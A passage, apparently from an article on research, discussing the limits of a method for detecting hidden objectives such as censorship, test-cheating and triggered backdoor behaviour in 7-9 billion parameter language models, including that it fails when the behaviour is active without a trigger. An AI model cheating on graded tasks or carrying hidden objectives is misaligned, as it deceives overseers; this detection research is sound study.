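The signal was weakest in the two models that companies had released for normal use. DeepSeek's only just passed the 5% mark on a second measure, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that either company deliberately trained its model to censor. The result for the cheating model is also less clear than it looks in the table. Nearly all of that model's extra training involved graded tasks, so the detector may have responded to that training and not to the tendency to cheat. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and the researchers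 wrote some of the test prompts to be close to the triggers.

The method assumes that the hidden behaviour stays inactive on ordinary prompts. If it were active on them, the copy would learn it too and the difference would vanish. The method would therefore not work on the kind of AI Steiner imagined, which has no trigger. Like TextCAVs, it also needs a clean model for comparison, which may not exist if the objective arose in ordinary training.
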